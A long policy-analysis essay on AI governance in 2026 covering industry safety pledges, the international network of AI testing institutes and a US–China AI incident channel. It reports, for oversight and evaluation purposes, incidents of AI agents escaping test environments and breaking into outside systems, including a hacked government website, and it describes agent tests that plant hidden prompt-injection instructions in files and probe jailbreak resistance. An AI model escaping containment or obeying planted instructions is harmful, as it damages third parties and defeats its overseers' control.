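Before Trump's lunch, his administration had shown that it could interrupt an American company's business. He signed an executive order on 2 June, which EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises as telling the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on security. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before their release, and that it disclaimed any licensing requirement. It also reports that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.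 OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice.

Going nineteen days without its best products is a heavy loss for a company in a close race. Since this episode, other developers that refuse a voluntary request from Washington have had to consider what other powers the government might use.

Meta, which in June had not agreed to a government review of its models, may have drawn that conclusion. Goryachev, writing on a personal blog, lists it with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as a participant in the testing framework that the White House had finalised by early August. He says the companies received protection for intellectual property, early access for trusted partners, political cover, and a say in which models would need testing. If so, the government was offering benefits for joining while still holding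 export powers it could use. This is only one person's account, though, and outsiders can't easily check it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials were withholding the details.

Companies also wanted things from Trump that had nothing to do with safety. They are building data centres across the country despite opposition from voters in both parties. After the lunch, Trump told reporters that the executives would do more to help with local schools or energy costs, and he predicted that data centres would become "very popular". Companies that need his support on data centres have a reason to sign a one-page accord when he wants them to.

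Rugaber and colleagues describe no threats at the lunch, and two of the country's largest technology companies left without signing. Washington's leverage is a plausible reason for the six signatures, but there is no direct evidence that officials used it to get them.

### What the companies said

The companies gave few reasons of their own. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called it "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but he seems to have meant something different. He warned that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

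Huang argued that trust and innovation do not conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned". This general argument for safety would have been an equally good reason for Nvidia to sign in Paris.

Microsoft and Amazon do not appear to have explained why they stayed out of the accord, or Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Amazon why they stayed out of the Paris Call. Every account of their motives is therefore an inference from what they did.

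### Testing the explanations

The most obvious possible explanation is that companies followed the wishes of their home government. On the day of the accord, Trump promised to "never stifle" AI and praised the industry for policing itself. Six weeks later his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. An American company that wanted to please the White House would have signed the accord but not the Paris pledge, which is what Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia did.

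The comparison with Seoul strengthens this explanation. All nine companies accepted the Seoul commitments, which the Paris declaration cites as groundwork and in some respects exceeds in leniency. The content of the Paris Call is therefore unlikely to have put off the five that stayed away. The administration, however, had changed. In 2023 and 2024 the White House was collecting detailed safety commitments of its own, while in 2026 it wanted a light touch. Companies had also seen outside groups use the Seoul pledge to embarrass signatories, and the developers were competing harder.

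But the home government's wishes cannot be decisive. Microsoft did the opposite of what this explanation predicts, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed a text that their own government had not. Only three of the nine companies on the latest Paris list come from countries whose governments signed: Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada) and Synthesia (the United Kingdom). Black Forest Labs is from Germany and Domyn is from Italy, and neither country signed.

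Meta's record is unusual, but its part in drafting the accord explains it well. Meta refused the EU code, never took part in the Hiroshima questionnaire and resisted government review of its models, yet it wrote a pledge that includes outside audits. The difference is probably who sees the results. Under the EU code a regulator can ask questions, while under the accord an auditor reports to Meta's own directors. Meta may therefore accept outside scrutiny when it chooses who carries it out, which refines the earlier suggestion that it dislikes such scrutiny. Nvidia also helped with the text and signed it. Similarly, France had not signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported, but then hosted its own declaration. Drafting cannot explain why Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a rival's text in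 Washington.

Those companies may have signed because the accord required little new work. Deutscher reports that the six had already adopted several of its practices, and Rugaber and colleagues found that companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. A start-up called AIUC had also published an audit standard in 2025, with advice from several AI companies. But existing practice did not determine who joined. Microsoft and Amazon had both published safety frameworks after Seoul and would have had little extra to do under the accord. Google had a framework before almost any other company but did not sign in Paris. Mistral did sign there, although it still had not published the framework it promised at Seoul.

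European business is no better an explanation. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon all earn a great deal in Europe, but only Microsoft signed. The Paris Call gives its members no easier access to the European market, and most EU governments did not sign it, so a company has little commercial reason to join beyond pleasing Macron. Google and Amazon had already signed the EU code, which does affect their dealings with a regulator, so they may have seen little to gain from another European text. Mistral's calculation was different because France's president was the host.

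Reporters have connected the accord with the hope of heading off binding law. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) placed it in the context of "massive global pressure" for regulation after a series of incidents in which models broke out of their test environments. Three days after the signing, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic-controlled Congress. A company that expects a less friendly legislature would want to show that self-regulation is working. However, the accord mentions that its steps may eventually become law, and no signatory has described it as a way to prevent legislation.

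This motive might also help to explain why some companies did not sign, though the explanation is not very convincing. If the accord persuades Congress to wait, the whole industry benefits, including Microsoft and Amazon, so those two could easily free-ride on the six large companies that had already signed. But the accord takes so little extra work that staying out saved them hardly any.

The hope of forestalling legislation poorly explains why a company would sign the Paris Call. Signatories ask for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" and accept the oversight of national authorities, and the governments among them recognise a need for clearer rules on who pays for large-scale damage. The text might attract a company that expects legislation and wants it to be predictable and similar in different countries. The declaration gives "legal certainty" as a reason to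 settle liability.

Recent incidents may explain why two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed both pledges. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI had to answer for the July break-in at Hugging Face, and in September it disclosed that an agent had hacked an Australian government website during testing. Both companies also needed investors' confidence. Basu reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. Another public promise about safety is more useful than usual to a company seeking investment. Hugging Face, which signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI, has an obvious interest in the promised warnings about incidents.

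Meta is the main difficulty for this explanation, because it had disclosed a testing incident of its own but did not sign in Paris. It may have felt less pressure because it had fewer incidents to explain, or because its advertising business pays for its AI work and it doesn't need to reassure new investors.

Microsoft remains the hardest case to explain, because it signed the pledge that its government had stayed out of but not the one that its government had arranged. The accord may have been meant for companies that train the most advanced models, and Microsoft and Amazon may have seen themselves mainly as suppliers of computing power to those companies, although Nvidia signed and it mainly supplies chips. Or neither company may have wanted to adopt a rival's draft at a few days' notice. With nine companies and half a dozen explanations, almost any pattern of signatures would fit at least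 one explanation, so a statement from Microsoft would be better evidence than all of these guesses.

### Critics, supporters and what came next

Critics said both pledges rely on good intentions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), told the Associated Press that the recent hacking incidents made it unwise to put "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objected to the accord's vague wording and argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at USC, was more favourable. He thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, and pointed out that innovation can also make models safer.

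In France, the AI safety non-profit CeSIA criticised the Paris Call for lacking teeth, Stanciuc reports. Months earlier, CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* had argued more generally that companies and governments will sooner or later abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. It called for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear power and sends inspectors. The new body would set common red lines for AI and check that everyone respected them.

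The record after Seoul gives CeSIA some support. A close reading of the Paris text also supports CeSIA's criticism of it. Neither Macron's office nor the companies that signed appear to have replied.

Some who share CeSIA's aims signed anyway. The civil society names on the Canadian list include LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, and SaferAI, which gave the companies' frameworks low marks. In July, Bengio had also joined CeSIA in an open letter to the president of the European Commission, which CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* presents as a call for the EU to apply its existing AI rules. Bengio evidently doesn't see a voluntary declaration and binding law as alternatives.

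Accepting weaker commitments to attract more signatories worked at Seoul but much less well in Paris. The qualifiers in the Paris Call kept it acceptable to open-weight developers and to companies with very different testing practices, and a stricter text might have attracted fewer signatures. But the United States, China, Google and Meta still stayed away. If they objected to the forum or to the politics of the moment, softer wording could not have won them over, and the drafters may have weakened the text somewhat for very little gain.

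Macron announced that the meeting had won commitments "from everyone" on its three priorities, although about 50 people attended and the first list had only 20 names. As at Seoul, the host had a reason to claim success early.

Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the British government hopes to bring international AI standards to the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Britain would be raising the standards with the two governments whose absence did most to limit the Paris Call.

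## The network of AI safety institutes: why technical agencies take part

Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security in November 2026, but the United States did not. All five belong to an international network of government bodies that test advanced AI, and the declaration, as published by Government.nl, recognises that this network can help make test results comparable between countries. The United States has stayed in the network through a change of government and two changes to its institute's name. Technical agencies seem to find it easier than presidents or companies to keep cooperating, partly because the network requires so little of them.

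### Ten members and a light structure

The US Commerce and State Departments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, at a two-day conference in San Francisco. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three areas of work: managing the risks of AI-generated content, testing foundation models (general models that developers use to build other products) and assessing the risks of advanced systems. The United States was the network's first chair.

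The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU takes part through its AI Office, which also enforces a law on AI models. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

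Taking part requires mainly staff time. The network has met alongside large research conferences that many of the staff would probably attend anyway. Its largest published test had 70 named contributors, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) estimates that members supplied between three people (Japan) and 14 (Australia). Even this can strain a small agency. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by the American think tank IAPS, proposes joint funding for a secretariat and for members that lack resources.

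China is the most important country outside the network, most likely because of security concerns. Most of the founding members were allies or close partners of the United States, and agencies that test models for hacking and weapons capabilities would hesitate to share findings with a rival's officials. China may also not have wanted to join a body chaired by the United States.

Chinese experts work with members' staff outside the network. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has contributors from Shanghai AI Lab, Alibaba, Huawei and a Chinese state research academy, alongside staff of several member institutes. The November 2026 report by Qiao and colleagues, which the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance helped lead, recommends that countries coordinate model evaluations so that they produce comparable evidence. The network has much the same purpose,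 so a disagreement about aims probably doesn't explain China's absence. The American and Chinese governments talk through a separate channel.

### What an agency gains

The network publishes its guidance and test reports, and Singapore put the data from one test online. These are public goods, so an agency could use them and leave the work to others. India, for instance, is not a member, but the network has tested models in Hindi and Telugu, two of India's largest languages.

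An agency still has less reason to free-ride than a company does. It has no customers to lose, so joining puts it at almost no competitive disadvantage. Much of the benefit also comes from doing the work, because staff who have translated test questions, watched models fail and argued over how to score the failures can run better tests of their own. These skills are scarce. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found most weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in setting up institutions.

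A shared method also makes one country's results more useful to another. In July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul, members completed their first guidance for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test developers' models. According to UK AISI's account of the meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), keep settings and scoring consistent, and get the best performance out of a model. A test that fails to draw out a model's best performance can make a dangerous model look harmless.

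Members have also divided up some harder questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems rather than models alone, Canada about how much evaluators should disclose, and France about what to test first when money and staff are short. Exchange between staff seems informal. UK AISI describes workshops where members show each other their tools, but mentions no secondments.

Membership can also improve an agency's standing at home. When Britain became the network's coordinator, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised that the country would "lead from the front" and "shape the global future of AI". A minister who has made such a promise has a reason to keep funding the agency that must carry it out.

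### Testing AI agents in nine languages

The network has published three joint tests. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The second test, in February 2025, covered hacking and the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts for this exercise, and staff had to check about 1,400 answers for a full set in one language.

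The third test, in July 2025, examined AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

The fraud and leaks part used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were direct requests to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a trap in them. A file the agent had to read might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or a batch of messages it had to post might include a password. The tools only simulated these actions.

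Members took most of the tasks from public benchmarks and translated both the tasks and the tools. Singapore then ran the tasks on its own testing software with two agents, a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely. Human annotators also judged the runs, with the models' verdicts kept on a separate sheet to avoid influencing them.

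The large model passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%, each in a single run. A failure did not necessarily mean that the agent did harm, because it could also fail by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by misusing a tool. The more useful finding is that the judge models' verdicts differed from the human ones in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. The gap was widest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An agency that hoped to save money by having a model grade its tests therefore learned that it still needs people who speak the language.

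In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two open models 119 challenges from two benchmarks and changed one setting at a time. Most settings had little effect on the results, which depended much more on the choice of benchmark. On the harder benchmark, one model reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling the limit barely improved its success rate, which is useful to know for agencies that pay for their own computing.

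Adan and colleagues used the published reports to work out what each member did in the second and third tests.

| Member | February 2025: languages and hacking | July 2025: agents |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the language part and ran all ten languages | Led and ran the fraud and leaks part |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran the hacking part | Led and ran the hacking part |
| Japan | Co-led the language part; ran its own tests in Japanese | Translated and annotated Japanese |
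| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran hacking tests |
| France | Supplied a hacking benchmark; annotated French | Supplied tasks; ran a variation with another model |
| South Korea | Annotated Korean | Ran variations in model size and settings |
| EU AI Office | Gave comments | Ran hacking tests |
| Canada | Translated and annotated Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and annotated Farsi; analysed hacking records |
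| Kenya | Annotated Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated and annotated Kiswahili |
| United States | Commented on the hacking analysis | Did not take part |

Singapore and Britain probably gained most, because the other members used their software, scoring guides and statistical methods. The EU AI Office got practice in testing agents a year before it had the legal power to demand access to models. Kenya got risks that matter locally, such as phishing and impersonation, included in the test, and its staff are co-authors of the report. But the reports do not record Kenya running any model, so it may not be able to repeat the test without help.

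Adan and colleagues argue that members in this position take part without real authority over what the network tests and how. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Canada did not run models either, so national wealth can't fully explain who does. The reports may leave out some of the participants' work, and it is unclear from them whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. For a small agency, supplying language skills while others pay for the computing may be a good arrangement, at least in the first few rounds.

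### Small budgets and secrets

Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of it having dedicated computing power. Rich countries can also give their institutes little money. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

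The joint tests largely avoided the problem of secrecy. The models named in the reports were already public. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which of their two models did worse, and Seah and colleagues identify theirs only by letters. This makes taking part easier, since no company has been embarrassed and no agency has to disclose what it knows about an unreleased system. But it also means a business or ministry can't use the results to pick a safer model.

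The Canadian institute's paper on disclosure argues for as much openness as possible, but recommends withholding test data on weapons and hacking and some findings about jailbreaks. Agencies have the most to learn from each other about these dangers, but information about them is also the hardest to share.

### The American and British institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute stayed in the network, led the hacking part of both joint tests that year and then became its coordinator.

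The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department made it the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological weapons. The department also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which gave the centre a reason to stay in international bodies. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". By November the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

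American contributions to the joint tests shrank over the same period. The United States chaired the launch and ran a 14-language evaluation in the pilot, but it only commented on the second test and did not take part in the third, although the hacking part of the third test used software that the American centre had published. The United States remained in the network. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, published *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, which announced what members had agreed about automated testing. The network's 2026 guidance builds on a NIST document, and UK AISI still listed the United States as a member in July 2026.

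Turmoil at home may now limit American participation more than any dislike of the network. The administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). According to ABC News, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will bias the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Unless the centre shares its results privately, partners abroad can no longer compare them with their own.

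### Measurement in place of safety

MLex reported the network's new name under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. Whether dropping the word kept members in the network or took away its purpose depends on what the network would have done under its old name.

The new name may have given the Americans a way to stay. Sending staff to a "safety" network would have been awkward for an agency with orders to promote innovation, but measurement is NIST's traditional business. NIST describes the aim of its AI Consortium, a partnership with outside organisations, as "a new measurement science". The timing also fits. The Americans missed the July 2025 test, the network changed its name in December, and members published their agreed practices the following February, which NIST announced. This evidence is only circumstantial, since NIST might have become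 more active anyway.

The network's work also changed less than its new name suggests. Seah and colleagues explain that their exercise, held under the old name, was meant to improve methods, and that the models' results were secondary. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* likewise presents the new name as a long-term commitment to rigorous and comparable testing.

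A sceptic would answer that the agencies saved the network by giving up its purpose. Its founders planned to assess the risks of advanced AI. The British announcement of the new name discusses trust, adoption and new jobs, and UK AISI's outline of the guidance covers how to test a model but not which results should delay a release. Adan and colleagues looked for joint tests published up to October 2026 and found none after the July 2025 test, though models became far more capable in that time.

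The lack of new tests is a more serious objection than the removal of "safety" from the network's name. Agencies can measure dangerous capabilities under any name, and members plan to work next on practices for testing AI agents. If they go on to test a current frontier model together, with American staff taking part, the name change will have been a minor concession. If they produce only guidance, the network will have kept its broad membership by giving up the limited technical cooperation it had.

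### Access that companies can refuse

Good methods are of limited use without access to the newest models, and most institutes have no legal right to that access. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. It planned to work with the British institute on feedback to the companies. An agency without such an agreement can learn something from a partner that has one, but confidentiality limits what the partner can share.

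Companies agree to government testing partly because it gives them free expert help. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which the company then fixed. Government testers may also know things about weapons that private testers don't, and a company can reassure customers by telling them that these experts have examined its model. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, which suggests that it doesn't find the testing a burden.

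Companies also face pressure to take part, because a request for access from Washington has been harder to treat as optional since Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models. The administration still hasn't published its voluntary testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't tell what happens to companies that refuse.

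Elsewhere, companies have faced few consequences for refusing or delaying access. Most of the developers that promised the British institute early access at Bletchley, for example, were slow to provide it. An institute without early access can test a model once it is on sale, but its findings then come too late to influence the release. African evaluators are usually in this position. None of the five benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues examined had documented access to a model before release. An agency can complain publicly about a company that denies it access, but it then risks losing access to the next model as well. For the same reason, it may be tempted to be lenient with a company that grants access.

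The EU AI Office is the only member of the network that can fine providers for refusing access. Other members may benefit if it shares its findings, but companies will expect it to keep confidential anything it legally compelled them to provide.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Adan and colleagues, 2026) argues that, now that leading companies have promised to let outside evaluators in, useful results also depend on giving evaluators enough time and computing power, and the freedom to choose their methods and publish what they find. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on testers that the companies select. That overlooks the government institutes, but since the American centre stopped publishing, Americans have had little from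 their own government to check those claims against.

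## Governments: broad declarations and a narrow channel between rivals

The testing agencies in the international network can compare methods without asking a president or prime minister to promise anything. A declaration between governments commits their leaders, at least formally, and the United States and China have been selective about which declarations they accept.

| Mechanism | United States | China |
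|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Declined | Signed |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Had not signed by 24 September | Had not signed by 24 September |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |
| San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, November 2026 | Led it | Outside it |

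The two mechanisms that both governments accepted require very little of them. But the Paris statement also required little, so low demands can't fully explain why both governments accepted these mechanisms.

### Two refusals in Paris

The AI Action Summit, which France hosted in February 2025, ended with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China, India and the European Union. The United States and the United Kingdom declined.

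The American government issued no separate explanation, but Vice-President JD Vance had attacked the thinking behind such statements in his summit speech. He said that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments.

A British government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement. Britain declined because the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security".

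The United States objected to governance that might go too far, while Britain complained that the statement was too vague about governance. Changing the text to satisfy one of them would have made it less acceptable to the other. Britain's reason was also convenient, because its government wanted good relations with the new American administration, though the prime minister's office denied that it was following the United States. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so it was not refusing to cooperate in general.

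### Why New Delhi attracted everyone

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced a declaration that the United States, the United Kingdom and China all signed. India's government counted 88 countries and international organisations as supporters of the declaration.

The Paris statement had listed better coordination of international governance among its priorities. The New Delhi declaration gave most of its space to skills, economic growth and wider access to AI, and described its initiatives as voluntary and non-binding. It treated safety mainly as a way to earn the trust people need before they adopt AI. The summit had organised its work around seven themes, which it called "chakras". CeSIA's criticism of voluntary principles refers to them in its title, which translates as "Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI".

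The United States signed without changing its position. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI". The softer text made signing easy, and the United States also had a diplomatic reason to sign. During the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, and refusing to sign India's declaration that week would have been awkward.

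Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with the reasons it gave a year earlier. If it stayed out in Paris because the text was too vague about governance, it should have objected at least as strongly to the New Delhi text. Perhaps Britain cared less about the wording than it had suggested, or no longer expected summit declarations to settle questions of governance. Its main ally was also signing this time, so joining had no diplomatic downside.

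### A stricter call without the leading powers

In September 2026, Finland and Norway made a more demanding proposal. Their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models asks for stronger control over the most capable models and raises the possibility of an international body. By 24 September, 22 states and the European Commission had signed it, but the United States, China and France had not.

Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so stricter controls would fall mainly on companies outside the signatory countries. That makes signing easier, much as the Kyoto Protocol was easier to join for countries that did not have to cut their emissions. The European Commission is a partial exception because it already enforces the AI Act and would have to apply some of the controls itself.

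A new body without the two leading powers, the United States and China, could still pool testing expertise or agree on conditions for selling models in its members' markets. It could not hold back development in either country, and holding back development is where the participation of every capable party matters. The call therefore depends on one or both of them joining later, but in the week it was launched, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

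### How AI entered the trade talks

By then the United States and China were negotiating with each other. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two governments planned to discuss the risks of frontier models before Xi Jinping visited Washington. These would be their first AI talks under the Trump administration, though Trump and Xi had discussed the subject in Beijing in May. The Biden administration had held one round, in Geneva in 2024.

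US and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during a trade negotiation between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The official Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers economics and trade until its last sentence, which adds that the teams also discussed AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a US proposal that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

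Trump was less encouraging in public. On 24 September, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Justice Department. Roytburg sees a gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy. But a promise to report incidents doesn't regulate any developer, which makes the two easier to reconcile.

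*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements both governments issued after the summit, which match almost word for word. The two governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference between the statements is the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement calls it AI throughout.

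Berkowitz also pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel, or what the two governments would tell each other. A government that wants to avoid an embarrassing call can decide that the incident didn't qualify.

### Has the dialogue met?

If the New York talks count, the dialogue met once before the leaders formally created it. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin from the Chinese state news agency, said that the "next round" would take place in November, which implies that there had already been one.

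It is less clear whether the November round took place. Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech Bessent gave shortly before 11 November. He said the two countries had begun their work "by establishing a new dialogue" and were still setting up the incident channel. He did not mention a meeting that month.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan, so it was a poor substitute for a session between specialists. Neither the official Chinese account nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mentions a separate round of AI talks.

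China was quicker to publicise progress on trade than on AI. Its commerce ministry announced that the two countries' new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The September talks are the only AI talks supported by public evidence, but officials may have held others privately, since they might prefer to discuss dangerous capabilities out of public view.

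### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Reports that Trump and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI came from Trump himself. In an NBC interview quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but admitted that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum.

The official Chinese account does not contain the phrase. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. This is a proposal by one leader. The same account does report an agreement on a plan for building more stable relations overall, so it does not leave out agreements as a rule.

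Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but then said that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second version would leave a good deal of room for autonomous weapons in smaller operations.

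The three accounts are compatible. The two leaders could have agreed in conversation that AI needs some limits, given human control of major military operations as an example, and left the rest undefined. But the accounts don't show that the two countries have adopted a set of safety rules. The military promise was only partly new, because Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Extending that principle to other major operations would be progress, but neither government has published a text showing how far it extends.

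### Why rivals might want a hotline

Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The comparison helps explain why two governments that refuse broader obligations could accept this channel.

If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test environment and disrupted Chinese hospitals, China's government might not be able to tell whether it was an accident or an attack. If China retaliated, both countries would lose. A prompt warning protects both the sender and the receiver, so a government has a reason to send one even though no treaty requires it.

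Sending the warning harms the sender, who admits a failure and may reveal something about its systems. Suppose this harm is 4 units, retaliation would do the sender 20 units of harm, and a warning always prevents retaliation. The sender is then better off warning if there is more than a 20% chance that the other country would otherwise trace the incident and mistake it for an attack. If the chance is 50%, silence leads to 10 units of harm on average, compared with 4 from warning. If it is 10%, the average harm from silence is only 2 units, so the sender is better off staying silent.

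The numbers are invented, but the incentive is general. The channel should work better for incidents that the other country is likely to notice on its own. If a model behaved alarmingly inside a laboratory without affecting anyone else's computers, the other country might learn a great deal about a shared danger from a report, but the laboratory's government would have little reason to make one.

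Governments give up almost nothing by agreeing to set up the channel. It doesn't limit how capable a country's models may be, how much computing power its companies may use or when they may release a product. It also doesn't give inspectors access to laboratories, where they could learn the secrets that each country most wants to protect. Having the channel doesn't put either government behind in the race, and neither can free-ride on the other because the channel is useless unless both take part.

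George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group made a similar point about the order of negotiations. He told Ng that both countries might choose something "relatively easy to start", which could build trust for harder subjects. Chen was talking about farm trade and counted AI among the contentious topics, but within AI, an incident channel is the easiest place to start.

The lack of inspection is also the channel's main weakness. A government that carried out a deliberate attack could call it an accident caused by a rogue AI agent, and the other side would have no agreed way to check. The United States and China started with an alert system, without the verification that might make its messages believable. Amodei of Anthropic had proposed a different order to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Countries would begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using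 AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and only then create a global alert system.

### Chip controls and the same treasury

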